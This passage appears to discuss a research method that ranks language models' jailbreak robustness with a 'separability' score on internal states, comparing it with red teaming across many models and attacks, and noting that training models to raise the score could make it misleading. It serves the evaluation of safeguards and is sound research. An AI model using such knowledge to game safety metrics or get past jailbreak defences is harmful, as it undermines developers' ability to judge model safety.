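Rankings based on the separability score agreed closely with those from red teaming across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, and used less than 1% of the tokens and running time. A developer could use the score to decide which of many checkpoints to test properly, even if separability does not affect refusal.

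They found that in versions of Qwen3-4B, better safety training went with a larger gap between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, as one would expect. But the jailbreaks were also further from an idealised pattern of refusal, which would be puzzling in a causal account, because a safer model might be expected to treat them more like requests it refuses. A ranking can be based on that relationship whichever way it runs, as long as it runs the same way for new models.

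A proper test of Lin and colleagues' method would therefore fix its settings, such as the number of directions and the weight given to each stage of a prompt, and then rank models and attacks that were not used to choose those settings. The score would also become a less reliable predictor if developers trained models to raise it, because the training might make the models' states easier to separate without making the models harder to jailbreak.
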